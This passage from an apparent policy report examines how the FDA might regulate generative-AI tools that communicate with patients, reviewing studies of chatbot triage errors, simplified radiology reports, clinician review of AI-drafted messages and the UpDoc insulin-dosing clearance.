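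Covington also notes that the FDA has not explained how positions on the grid correspond to device classes I, II and III, or how much benchmarking, clinical confirmation or monitoring each region would require. Two companies could therefore agree that version C directs action with severe consequences, yet one could plan a retrospective test and the other a randomised trial. The FDA is considering whether closer monitoring after sale could justify accepting more uncertainty beforehand.

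According to FDA Law Blog, the FDA has skipped an earlier step. A maker normally derives its pass marks from its design requirements for the product, but the agency does not discuss how to write such requirements for a device whose output varies. The blog also notes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. The proposal is still useful because its ten elements are far more specific than a general duty to validate, but the overlap suggests that the FDA could already ask for much of this evidence.

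The legal basis is less certain for products that act like doctors. In the United States, states license clinicians and the FDA regulates devices. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. This is a bigger problem for version D than for version A.

Some device makers license models they cannot inspect, so the FDA has suggested voluntary master files. A model developer would confidentially give the agency details such as the source of the training data, known failures, results for different patient groups and commitments to announce updates, and a device maker could refer to the file with the developer's permission. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove its own product safe and effective.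 The FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to take part. A general-purpose developer that earns little from medical devices may see no reason to reveal its training data to a regulator.

### Disagreements in the public comments

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) notes in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the comments came from patients, health care providers and device companies.

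The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but says that neither manufacturers nor reviewers have a consistent way to place a product on them. It agrees with the FDA that "talk to your doctor" does not make advice less directive, but it wants criteria for what does, with worked examples from different fields of medicine. This request is fair, because even a dozen graded answers to "Is 6.1 dangerous?" would help the maker of version A more than a general definition of directiveness.

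The Chamber, which fears sharp thresholds between categories, wants the FDA to use the grid to plan evidence and manage risk, not as a new classification system that decides a product's route to market. The gradual requirements it favours would reduce the incentive to keep version A's answers vague. They would also give companies more to argue about, because a gradual scale has no obvious point at which a maker must run a clinical study.

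The makers and users of these tools disagree about who should be accountable for them. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance because they consider those companies best equipped to evaluate the products. Comments on an earlier FDA request about monitoring AI devices in use were similarly split. Healthcare Dive reported that medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting and patients wanted stronger reporting, while device companies asked the agency to rely on its existing rules.

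The providers have the stronger argument about product faults, because a hospital cannot inspect or repair a licensed model. But hospitals control some of the conditions that affect how well a tool works. If a hospital disconnects version B from its medication records, the drafts will get worse, and the maker may not find out.

Some people MedTech Dive interviewed in September wanted the FDA to look beyond products sold as medical. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, called for more oversight of chatbots whether or not their makers market them for health. That would include the general assistants that many patients already ask about their blood results. The discussion paper leaves these assistants out unless they have a device function.

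The Chamber also objects to "competency" as a standard. It argues that the word implies a general, human-like ability, and that the FDA should instead evaluate whether a device performs specific tasks reliably within its intended use. The two approaches differ less in practice than they seem to, because the FDA would already choose elements to suit the intended use, and the Chamber's own list of tasks includes two of the FDA's ten elements, gathering information from the patient and recognising when a case needs escalation. But the objection is a good one when applied to how patients would understand the word. If a company could advertise that version A had passed a competency examination, a patient might reasonably trust its advice about tonight's tablet, even though the examination had covered only its explanations of laboratory reports.

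## How much harm a wrong or unclear message can do

The case for lighter rules depends on communication errors being mostly minor. The earlier calculation of expected harm used invented error rates, but researchers have measured real ones in unedited replies to patients and in plain-language versions of medical reports. They know much less about how often patients act on these errors and what happens when they do.

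### Three ways to fail with a potassium of 6.1

Version A could wrongly tell the patient that a potassium level of 6.1 is normal. It could give the right number and explain potassium's role well, but omit the laboratory's note to contact a doctor the same day. Or it could correctly say "your potassium is raised and needs prompt review", but the patient could take "prompt" to mean the appointment in three weeks.

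Software verification can catch a changed number, and human factors testing can reveal a misunderstanding, but finding an omission often takes someone who knows what the text should contain. Patients are unlikely to notice a missing instruction because nothing in the text prompts them to ask about it.

### Unedited replies to patients' messages

In 2023, for *The effect of using a large language model* (2024), Chen, Guevara and colleagues had GPT-4 draft replies to 100 simulated messages from cancer patients. An oncologist had edited the messages for realism. Six radiation oncologists made 156 assessments of the drafts, because some drafts had two assessors. In 11 assessments (7.1%) they saw a risk of severe harm if the draft was sent unedited, and in one (0.6%) a risk of death.

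Most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the case was or conveyed it badly, while wrong medical facts were a smaller problem. The drafts averaged 169 words, compared with 34 for the oncologists' own replies. They contained more education and self-care advice but were less likely to tell the patient to come in. For example, a draft might explain potassium accurately and at length without mentioning that the patient should go to hospital that day.

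Chen and colleagues still considered the drafts generally acceptable. Their rates come from cancer patients asking about symptoms, so the danger is probably lower in a typical inbox, where many messages are about appointments and forms.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, from November 2026, tested three models newer than GPT-4 on patients' questions about breathing problems. Each model gave 150 replies, 50 of them to high-risk questions. Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the patient needs.

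| Model | Under-triage, all questions | Under-triage, high-risk questions | Recognised every warning sign, high-risk questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 8% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 16% | 78% |
| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 22% | 68% |

All three models did worst in the high-risk cases, where errors matter most. The error rate also varied almost threefold between models, but a rule based only on intended use would treat products built on them alike. The high-risk figures are rough, since ChatGPT-5.5's 8% represents only four replies.

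Omissions were more common than dangerous advice in *Large language models for late-life depression*, another 2026 test. Major safety errors appeared in 5.6% of ChatGPT's replies, 10% of Gemini's and 16.7% of those from Doubao, a Chinese chatbot. Among replies scored for safety-netting, which means telling patients what to watch for and when to seek help, it was complete in only 73% of ChatGPT's, 63% of Gemini's and 50% of Doubao's.

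*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* found that unedited drafts generally matched clinicians' replies on information quality and often did better on empathy. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, found that most of this research used simulated or de-identified messages.

### Plain-language reports and discharge letters

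The benefits are clearest when a model rewrites a document that the patient already has. In the review *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, readers rated their understanding of the radiologists' original reports at 2.16 out of 5 on average, and of the simplified versions at 4.04. According to the review, this matters for access because US law requires health care providers to release results to patients immediately, so patients often see them before a doctor has called. In the UK, about 40% of adults struggle with health content, and radiology departments say they cannot handle large numbers of patient queries.

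People can think they understand a text when they don't. In *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, Bert, Rosset and colleagues (2026) therefore asked participants questions with right and wrong answers. They wrote a fictional Italian hospital discharge letter, had GPT-4 simplify it in 2023, and left the result unedited. Participants received either the original or the simplified letter, depending on whether their age was odd or even.

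Among 341 adults recruited online, the median score was 4 out of 5 with the simplified letter and 2 with the original. For those with no health care background, the median was 3.5 with the simplified letter and 1 with the original. Even among 791 medical and nursing students, the simplified letter raised the median from 3 to 4 out of 6.

The simplified letter did not significantly improve either group's ability to find the date of the follow-up appointment. This exception is small but important, because the date is the part of the letter the patient has to act on. Two doctors found no invented content in the rewrite, but the study used essentially one letter, so it cannot show how often GPT-4 would introduce an error into others.

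Reviews of many documents give a better idea of error rates. In the radiology review, 7.2% of simplified reports had an error, based on 13 studies, and 0.9% had a clinically significant error, based on only two. Clinicians rated accuracy at 4.45 out of 5, but their agreement that a report had no potential for harm averaged only 3.79. They rated GPT-4's accuracy higher than GPT-3.5's, so later models may do better still.

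A trial with real patients found more serious errors. In *A Prospective Controlled Trial of Large Language Model-based Simplification* (2025), researchers alternately assigned 200 adults with cancer to receive their standard CT report or a version simplified by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Patients given the simplified version had a median reading time of two minutes, compared with seven for the standard report, and reported much better comprehension and less mental effort.

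A radiologist had to review each simplified report, and the reviews found these faults:

| Fault | Share of simplified reports | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 6% | 4% |
| Omission | 7% | 4% |
| Inappropriate addition | 3% | 0% |

Between 4% and 8% of the reports therefore had a severe fault, depending on how many had both a severe error and a severe omission. That is well above the review's 0.9%, perhaps because cancer staging reports are complicated and studies define severity differently. The error rates describe the model's work alone, but the gains in comprehension came from the model and radiologist together, so a company could not fairly cite those gains as evidence for selling the model without the radiologist.

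Readers may also prefer a text that leaves things out. *Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models via Few-Shot Prompting* (Reimann, Haug and colleagues, 2026) compared two simplified versions of each of 64 reports from a German clinic for older people, one written by Google's Gemma-3-27B and the other by a doctor. Older lay readers who did not know who had written each version gave the model's an average of 17.3 points out of 20 and the doctors' 15.0. But the doctors' versions were about two-thirds longer, and both expert reviewers judged them more complete. The lay readers did not rate completeness, which would have been hard for them to judge. If the maker of version A relied on customer ratings, it might reward the model for dropping warnings.

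There is much less evidence on translation. *Development and expert radiologist validation of a custom pipeline* describes a tool that explained 100 CT reports on colorectal cancer in English and Hindi. Radiologists considered 97 of the explanations accurate. In the other three, the tool wrongly assumed in one Hindi text that the patient had had an operation, mistook thickening after surgery for a return of the cancer in one English text, and misread a thickened bladder wall as progression of the disease in both languages. It omitted minor findings from 39% of reports but none that called for action, though with a sample of 100, the true rate of such serious omissions could still be as high as about 3%. A patient who reads only Hindi cannot use the English original to catch a mistake.

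### When the patient misunderstands a correct message

Even a clear and accurate explanation can change what a patient does. In a July 2025 survey at the University of California, San Francisco, 1,815 Americans imagined they were patients and read three lung-screening reports, each followed by a ChatGPT summary that a radiologist had checked. According to RSNA's *Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports*, the summaries improved reported comprehension, reduced anxiety, and made people more willing to wait for a scheduled appointment instead of calling the doctor the same day.

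Waiting benefits someone with a clear scan and saves the doctor a phone call, but it could be fatal for someone with a potassium of 6.1. One of the three lung reports was highly suspicious for cancer, so a maker should separately check the effect of its summaries of urgent results. Everyone in the survey read the original report before the summary, so some of the improvement may come from reading about the same scan twice.

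Having another language model play the patient does not yet work well as a way for makers to find such misunderstandings. *Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* compared four models with 99 members of the public, and all four models overestimated how easily people could find information in the summaries. For three of the summaries, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always indicated that the facts were identifiable, while most people answered that the text did not give them clearly or that they did not know.

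### The Oxford experiment on using chatbots for medical advice

An Oxford study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026), found a very large gap between the knowledge in a model and what its users learn from it. The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios from a set of ten, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked them to decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and to list the conditions they had considered. Participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

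| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People without a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as those with one, and were significantly better at naming a relevant condition.

The information was lost in two stages. When people described the scenario themselves, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. Even when the models suggested a correct condition, many users did not include it in their final answer. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and users were poor at choosing between them.

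The models were inconsistent too. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Version A partly avoids the first problem because it receives the complete laboratory report, though it may still lack information about the patient's symptoms and medicines. It does not avoid the second problem, because a patient can read a sentence about heart rhythm and still misunderstand what to do.

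Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and did not test later models. They expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether the public would get better results from them. In their study, benchmark scores were a poor guide to how well people did with a model. In some cases, a model scored above 80% on a subject, but people using it for the same subject succeeded less than 20% of the time. Simulated patients also did better than real people and hardly predicted where real people would fail.

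### Whether consumer chatbots recognise emergencies

Researchers have tested the emergency advice of newer products, but without human users. In January 2026, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, which then ran on a version of GPT-5 mini (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 60 cases and varied details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had played down the symptoms, which produced 960 replies. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now.

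The model chose too low a level in 33 of 64 replies (52%) about two kinds of emergency: a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In several replies, the model mentioned a danger sign but then discounted it, for instance because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In a further test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, it did not choose too low a level in any of 128 replies.

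The test prompts resemble what a customer of version A might ask. For cases with laboratory results, the prompt includes a statement that the results have just appeared in the patient's portal, and questions about what they might mean and how urgently to act. Adding test results and other measurements raised accuracy on the clear-cut cases from 55% to 78%, mostly because the model stopped sending people with harmless conditions to a doctor. The measurements did not help in the emergencies.

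The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a patient with kidney disease, leg cramps and high potassium. The doctors accepted either going to the emergency department or seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Across the 12 scenarios with this pair of answers, 99.5% of ChatGPT Health's replies were acceptable, but it chose the slower option 73% of the time. For a potassium of 6.1 in someone taking an ACE inhibitor, a two-day wait could be too long.

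The 52% figure depends heavily on how the researchers asked the question. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six models on the basic versions of the same four emergency cases: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They did not test ChatGPT Health itself.

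With the original prompt, these models under-triaged 17% of the time. When they could answer a patient-style message in their own words, the rate rose to 50%, but every answer counted as under-triage advised the patient to be seen the same day. The four-level scale has no same-day option, so the judges scored that advice as 24 to 48 hours. In a related experiment on an asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but in only 4 of 25 when it had to pick a letter.

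So neither 17% nor 52% is a reliable estimate of how often patients would get dangerous advice. The asthma case remains a concern, since it accounted for all eight errors the newer models made with the original prompt. These models recognise textbook emergencies well but are less reliable when the danger lies in how the illness is likely to progress. A high potassium level in someone who feels fine is closer to the second kind of emergency.

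A maker cannot solve this by having the chatbot report its uncertainty. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) used 112 written cases and asked each chatbot to rate its confidence. The chatbots underrated an emergency 23 times and reported high confidence each time.

### Ratings of potential harm are not counts of injuries

None of these studies counted injuries. In most of them, doctors judged whether a text could cause harm, which assumes the patient would read and act on it. Some patients would phone the clinic anyway, so the ratings may overstate the danger. They may also understate it, because lay readers can misunderstand a text in ways that doctors don't foresee.

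The benefits are uncertain for similar reasons. Better comprehension scores do not show that patients took their medicines correctly or kept more appointments, and no study in the radiology review examined simplified reports in real-world use. Many of the models are also out of date. Even ChatGPT-5.5 is older than GPT-5.6, which Flathers and colleagues audited in 2026.

### Which communication tasks are low-risk

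The evidence supports treating some communication as low-risk. This includes explaining medical terms, giving general background, and simplifying reports whose findings are normal or change slowly, as long as the patient also keeps the original. Serious errors in this work appear to be uncommon, so the earlier argument for a short test instead of a long trial applies here.

Discharge letters are a harder case because a model can safely simplify the account of what happened in hospital, but an error in a dose, a follow-up date or a list of warning signs could do much more damage. One study in one additional language is too little evidence for a general conclusion about translation.

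The risk is not low when a model replies to a patient who describes new symptoms, or when it explains a cancer staging report or any result that may need action within days. In these tasks, several percent of the unedited output contained severe faults or under-triaged the patient, as did more than 20% of the weakest model's replies to high-risk questions about breathing.

If the maker of version A sells it for use with any laboratory report, it will handle both low-risk and high-risk results, and the patient may not know which kind they have.

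## Whether review by a clinician makes drafted messages safe

With version B, the clinician who reads the draft can add a missing instruction or phone the patient instead. If clinicians catch nearly all serious errors, the error rates of unedited drafts matter much less, and regulators can reasonably ask for less evidence about version B than about version A.

The law already gives this review a lot of weight. The FDA leaves some decision support outside device law partly because a professional can independently review its basis, and California waives its AI disclaimer for messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Dutch university hospital in Groningen considered its drafting tool exempt from EU device law because the tool had no medical purpose and gave no decision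 support. The hospital added that a clinician always reviews the output.

Regulators ask for much less proof that clinician review works. The FDA says only that developers may sometimes need usability testing to check whether professionals can review a recommendation independently. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) observes that guidance on clinical AI consistently calls for human oversight but rarely explains how to tell whether it is working. The FDA warns about automation bias, but Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* points out that the agency supports the warning with a single 2004 article from an aerospace institute. Researchers have since tested automation bias with language models.

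### The simulation by Biro and colleagues

The experiment closest to version B appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Biro and Ratwani, in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, describe how they and their colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-generated draft replies. Four of the drafts contained errors:

- a typing error in the name of a medicine;
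- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination;
- a reply that misjudged the urgency of a possible blood clot;
- a reply that put a child's symptoms down to a stomach bug and did not mention diabetic ketoacidosis.

The 20 doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it. On average they missed two-thirds of the four faulty drafts, and at least 13 doctors missed each one, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Only one doctor corrected all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 35% to 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited, and that only five noticed the missing ketoacidosis.

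These figures imply that for every faulty draft, at least four doctors changed the text but left the error in. A hospital that treats editing as proof of careful review would have counted those replies as checked. In a survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the tool and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

The study was small, and doctors may be less careful when no real patient is waiting. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, which should have made the doctors suspicious. A more serious limitation is that the study had no comparison group of doctors writing replies without drafts, so some of the doctors who missed the ketoacidosis might have missed it without a draft too.

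### Doctors with and without a draft

Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, made that comparison on a safer subject. Nine eye doctors in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a GPT-4o draft directly, and a third told the model what to change. Other doctors then rated the answers without knowing which method had produced each one.

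| | From scratch | Edited directly | Edited by instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated harmful | 14 | 7 | 5 |
| Drafts the doctor changed | – | 23.6% | 35.4% |
| Average time per answer | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Average length | 90 characters | 335 characters | 352 characters |

Answers that began as language-model drafts were harmful less often than answers the doctors wrote themselves, which were much shorter and sometimes left out what the patient needed. This is good evidence for drafting tools, but it doesn't show that the doctors were good at catching errors, because most of the drafts were already sound.

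The doctors did catch some important mistakes. One draft said that surgeons do not put a needle in the eye during the operation, and a doctor corrected it. But one doctor, who would have advised waiting two weeks before washing the hair, left in advice to wait one week because it was "not completely wrong". The times in the study imply that doctors approved an unchanged draft after about 21 seconds on average, not much longer than it takes to read one.

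*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* also shows why a comparison group matters. An audit of 50 drafts found six omissions, but when six doctors wrote notes on the same cases by hand, they left out the same items 58% of the time, so those details were probably unimportant. The audit also found one fabricated detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed it, but the least experienced one did not.

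### Randomised evidence on automation bias

The best experiment on wrong advice from a language model concerns diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which researchers randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to two groups and gave them six written cases. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. One group saw the original recommendations, and the other saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

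The doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases. For the doctors given some flawed advice, the figures were 73.3% and 76.1%. If these averages cover all six cases, a wrong recommendation had a larger effect than the gap between the groups, because half the advice in the second group was sound. NEJM Clinician notes that about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the model. All the doctors had the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped, only that trained doctors still did worse when some of the advice was wrong.

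*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in working clinics, compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment with the notes of doctors who did not. A statistical classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, and they did not differ significantly on diagnosis, tests or treatment. This suggests that doctors did not copy the assessments wholesale, but the comparison did not measure how often they noticed a wrong one. The doctors also had a patient to question, unlike a clinician answering a written message.

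### What hospitals have measured

Hospitals began using drafted replies in 2023. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers early American pilots, and in most of them clinicians used between 12% and 36% of the drafts. In one pilot, clinicians used only 2.6% with little or no editing.

Two later reports give more detail, though their data also end in 2024. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) covered 75 health professionals in New York, who received more than 55,000 messages over about ten months, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. The Groningen study covered 919 replies by 100 clinicians over 16 weeks.

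| | New York | Groningen |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians started from the draft | 19.4% | 58% |
| Median time with a draft | 331 seconds | 153 seconds |
| Median time without one | 355 seconds | 157 seconds |
| Median length with and without a draft | – | 54 and 34 words |

The Groningen figures for the time and length of replies written with a draft cover only replies that kept at least a tenth of the draft's wording. Those made up about a quarter of all replies, because clinicians who started from a draft often deleted nearly all of it. Drafts saved typing time, but clinicians spent longer reading before they began to write, so the total time hardly changed. In New York, the tool also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered, which gave staff more text to look through.

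A larger 2026 analysis covers 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors at a rural American health system. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes how researchers compared AI replies with real ones. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that the drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work.

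Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues interpret their results as a sign of safe use, but they did not count errors in the messages that clinicians sent. How much a clinician edits a draft does not show whether the message is safe, as Biro's simulation with doctors demonstrated. The New York figures also measure use and speed, not harm. Hospitals therefore know very little about which mistakes reach patients, although they know a fair amount about whether clinicians like the drafts.

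### Why a rarer error can be harder to catch

The number of errors that reach patients depends on the model and the reviewer together:

**errors reaching patients = drafts × error rate × (1 − share caught)**

Suppose a group of hospitals uses version B to draft 100,000 replies a year, and clinicians review and send every draft. The numbers are invented, except for the 33% in the second row, which is close to the result of Biro's simulation.

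| Illustrative case | Drafts with a serious error | Share caught | Errors reaching patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, careful review | 2,000 (2%) | 90% | 200 |
| First model, weak review | 2,000 (2%) | 33% | 1,340 |
| Better model, careful review | 500 (0.5%) | 90% | 50 |
| Better model, relaxed review | 500 (0.5%) | 50% | 250 |

With the first model, nearly seven times as many errors reach patients under weak review as under careful review, which catches 90% of them. The better model makes a quarter as many errors. But if clinicians review its drafts less carefully and catch fewer than 60% of the errors, more reach patients than with the first model under careful review.

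Such a fall is plausible. A clinician who reviews 20 drafts a day would see a serious error about every two and a half working days with the first model, and every ten with the second. After nine days of sound drafts, the clinician would naturally read the next one less closely. Biro and colleagues suspected that something similar had happened in their simulation, because most of the drafts were fine. But they did not vary the error rate, so their results don't show how quickly attention declines as errors become rarer.

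By the same arithmetic, if clinicians make a serious mistake in 0.5% of the replies they write themselves, they would have to catch 75% of the first model's errors just to match that rate when using its drafts.

### What helps a reviewer

Review works only if clinicians have time to check the drafts and actually check them. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of health professionals, found that those using generative AI for clinical documents checked an average of 70% of the documents line by line, although 64% of these users had come across a clinically relevant error. Those who trusted the tools more checked less. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 41% of British general practitioners who used AI note-takers said they corrected nearly every note, while 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer.

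Having the source in view also helps reviewers notice omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) compares published results on how often people notice them. The doctors in Biro's study caught between a quarter and a third of omissions, about the same as for factual errors. In another study, clinicians who had the source document alongside caught 50.4%, still only about half. The tasks were different, so the source may not explain the whole gap.

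Reviewers do better still when they already know what the text should contain. *For the record*, a review of voice tools in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor checking a note of a consultation they have just held can compare it with their memory, but the doctor who opens version B's draft may never have met the patient. The screen should therefore show the potassium result, the medication list and the latest kidney test beside the draft. An explanation written by the model is a poor substitute, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice.

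Expertise gives some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Hospitals often assign the inbox to whoever is available, and that person may not be the one most likely to notice that a reply about potassium lacks a warning.

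### Remedies that researchers have tested

Biro and Ratwani suggest that developers highlight critical text, such as the names of medicines. This might have helped with the misspelt name, but software can't highlight a warning that isn't in the draft.

Training clinicians to stop and reflect may not make their review of drafts more reliable. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a 2014 trial in which teaching medical students "cognitive forcing", a set of habits for questioning a first impression, did not reduce diagnostic errors, though the trial did not involve AI drafts. A screen that makes the clinician enter the urgency of a case before showing the draft might work better, because the clinician would form a view first, but it would also use up some of the time the tool is meant to save.

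Software that looks for omissions is more promising. *OmitEHR* (2026) presents a tool that compares AI-written hospital summaries with the patient's record and lists what may be missing. Two clinicians reviewed its top ten suggestions for each of 25 summaries. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 for a checker built on GPT-5-mini. Both confirmed only 2.8, so experts differ about what a summary should include. The test covered summaries, not messages, and did not measure whether busy doctors would act on the list.

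Automated checkers have so far found errors in fewer drafted patient messages than doctors have. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), two versions of a checker flagged errors in 43 and 36 of 100 drafts, while doctors flagged errors in 57. The doctors may have found so many partly because they were asked to look for errors, whereas the doctors in Biro's study were trying to answer their messages. They also counted departures from the clinic's workflow as errors. An automated checker is most useful if it misses different errors from the clinician, so developers should measure the two together.

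### How much credit review should receive

Supporters of lighter rules for version B are right that review is a safeguard. Doctors remove made-up details, correct bad advice and discard many drafts. In the cataract study, answers that began as drafts were safer than those the doctors wrote themselves. A regulator that ignored this would treat version B like a chatbot that writes to patients unsupervised, which would be unfair to the maker and could deprive patients of better replies.

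The studies do not support a single figure for how many errors clinicians catch. Clinicians caught about a third of the errors in Biro's simulation, while five doctors in six caught the invented splint. A maker that wants review to count as a safeguard should measure how many errors the intended clinicians catch on a normal workload, and the planted errors should include omissions in urgent cases. A comparison group should answer the same messages without drafts.

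Such a test needs fewer drafts if more of them are faulty, but frequent errors also make reviewers more alert than they would be at work. At a realistic error rate of 0.5%, clinicians would have to review 40,000 drafts to encounter 200 faulty ones. Fifty clinicians reading 20 drafts a day would need 40 working days. A maker could reasonably use a higher error rate to save time, as long as the regulator treats the result as the best that review is likely to achieve. Without such a test, the regulator should not require less evidence for drafts about results like a potassium of 6.1 just because a clinician will review and send them.

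## When design limits and later monitoring can replace clinical trials

On 23 December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, a diabetes product, without any clinical testing. UpDoc talks to patients about their blood sugar and tells them how much insulin to take. It is comparable to Version D, which has the most obvious need for a clinical trial because it changes the dose of a medicine and a wrong dose can kill. If the FDA's decision was sound, some treatment tools can safely reach patients with much less evidence than their purpose suggests they need.

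### How UpDoc sets a dose

UpDoc is a prescription product for adults with type 2 diabetes. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes it as a website for clinicians, a phone app for patients, and a cloud program with a "Conversation Service" and a "Clinical Service".

The clinician sets a treatment plan, which includes the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target range for blood glucose and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, insulin taken and symptoms by typing or by talking to a conversational agent. A connected glucose meter can also send readings directly. The Clinical Service applies the clinician's rule to this information and returns the next dose, so the agent does not choose it.

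The company's own summary, which the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter, lists further limits:

- A dose can rise or fall by no more than 20% at a time, unless the clinician sets a different limit.
- Increases can happen only every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin. Decreases can happen daily, but repeated ones trigger a review by the clinician.
- A symptom that the plan covers may change the dose or lock the system.
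- Any other symptom locks the system, and the app tells the patient to seek medical attention.

The lock on unlisted symptoms is the most useful of these limits for a conversational product. When a patient mentions a symptom that isn't on the list, UpDoc stops giving doses, whereas a language model on its own would usually try to answer. Some patients with a harmless rash will lose their dosing advice until they reach a clinician, but that is a reasonable tradeoff to avoid raising insulin in someone who is newly ill.

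### What the FDA accepted as evidence

UpDoc's predicate was Hygieia's d-Nav System, which also calculates the next insulin dose from glucose readings and a clinician's instructions. The main differences are that d-Nav users enter data on a keypad and d-Nav does not record symptoms. The FDA cleared UpDoc less than three months after receiving the submission.

The company tested the software, its cybersecurity, and whether patients and clinicians could use the product without dangerous mistakes. The FDA's summary lists clinical studies as "Not applicable".

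The argument for this decision is that the dosing calculation is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same dose. Engineers can check it exhaustively against the clinician's rule, and a trial would add little to that check. However, a trial would have shown whether patients follow the agent's instructions and how often their blood sugar falls too low. The FDA concluded that the human factors tests adequately demonstrated safe use, but its summary omits the number of participants and the mistakes they made.

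The FDA's evidence for SmartAdjust, another insulin product cleared by the same route, included a clinical study. SmartAdjust automates insulin dosing for people with type 2 diabetes, and participants' blood sugar control was better than before the study. SmartAdjust acts without waiting for the patient, whereas UpDoc gives an instruction that the patient can question. This difference justifies some of the gap in evidence between the two products, but probably not all of it, because few patients would question an instruction to go from 30 units to 36.

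### The company's claim about language models

The FDA's documents on UpDoc do not use the term "language model". The claim that UpDoc uses one comes from the company, which announced UpDoc on 25 June 2026 as the first FDA-cleared platform of its kind with patient-facing language models, according to HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026). HLTH says the announcement refers to the December clearance, but on the day of the announcement Innolitics cautioned in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) that the company might have meant a newer one.

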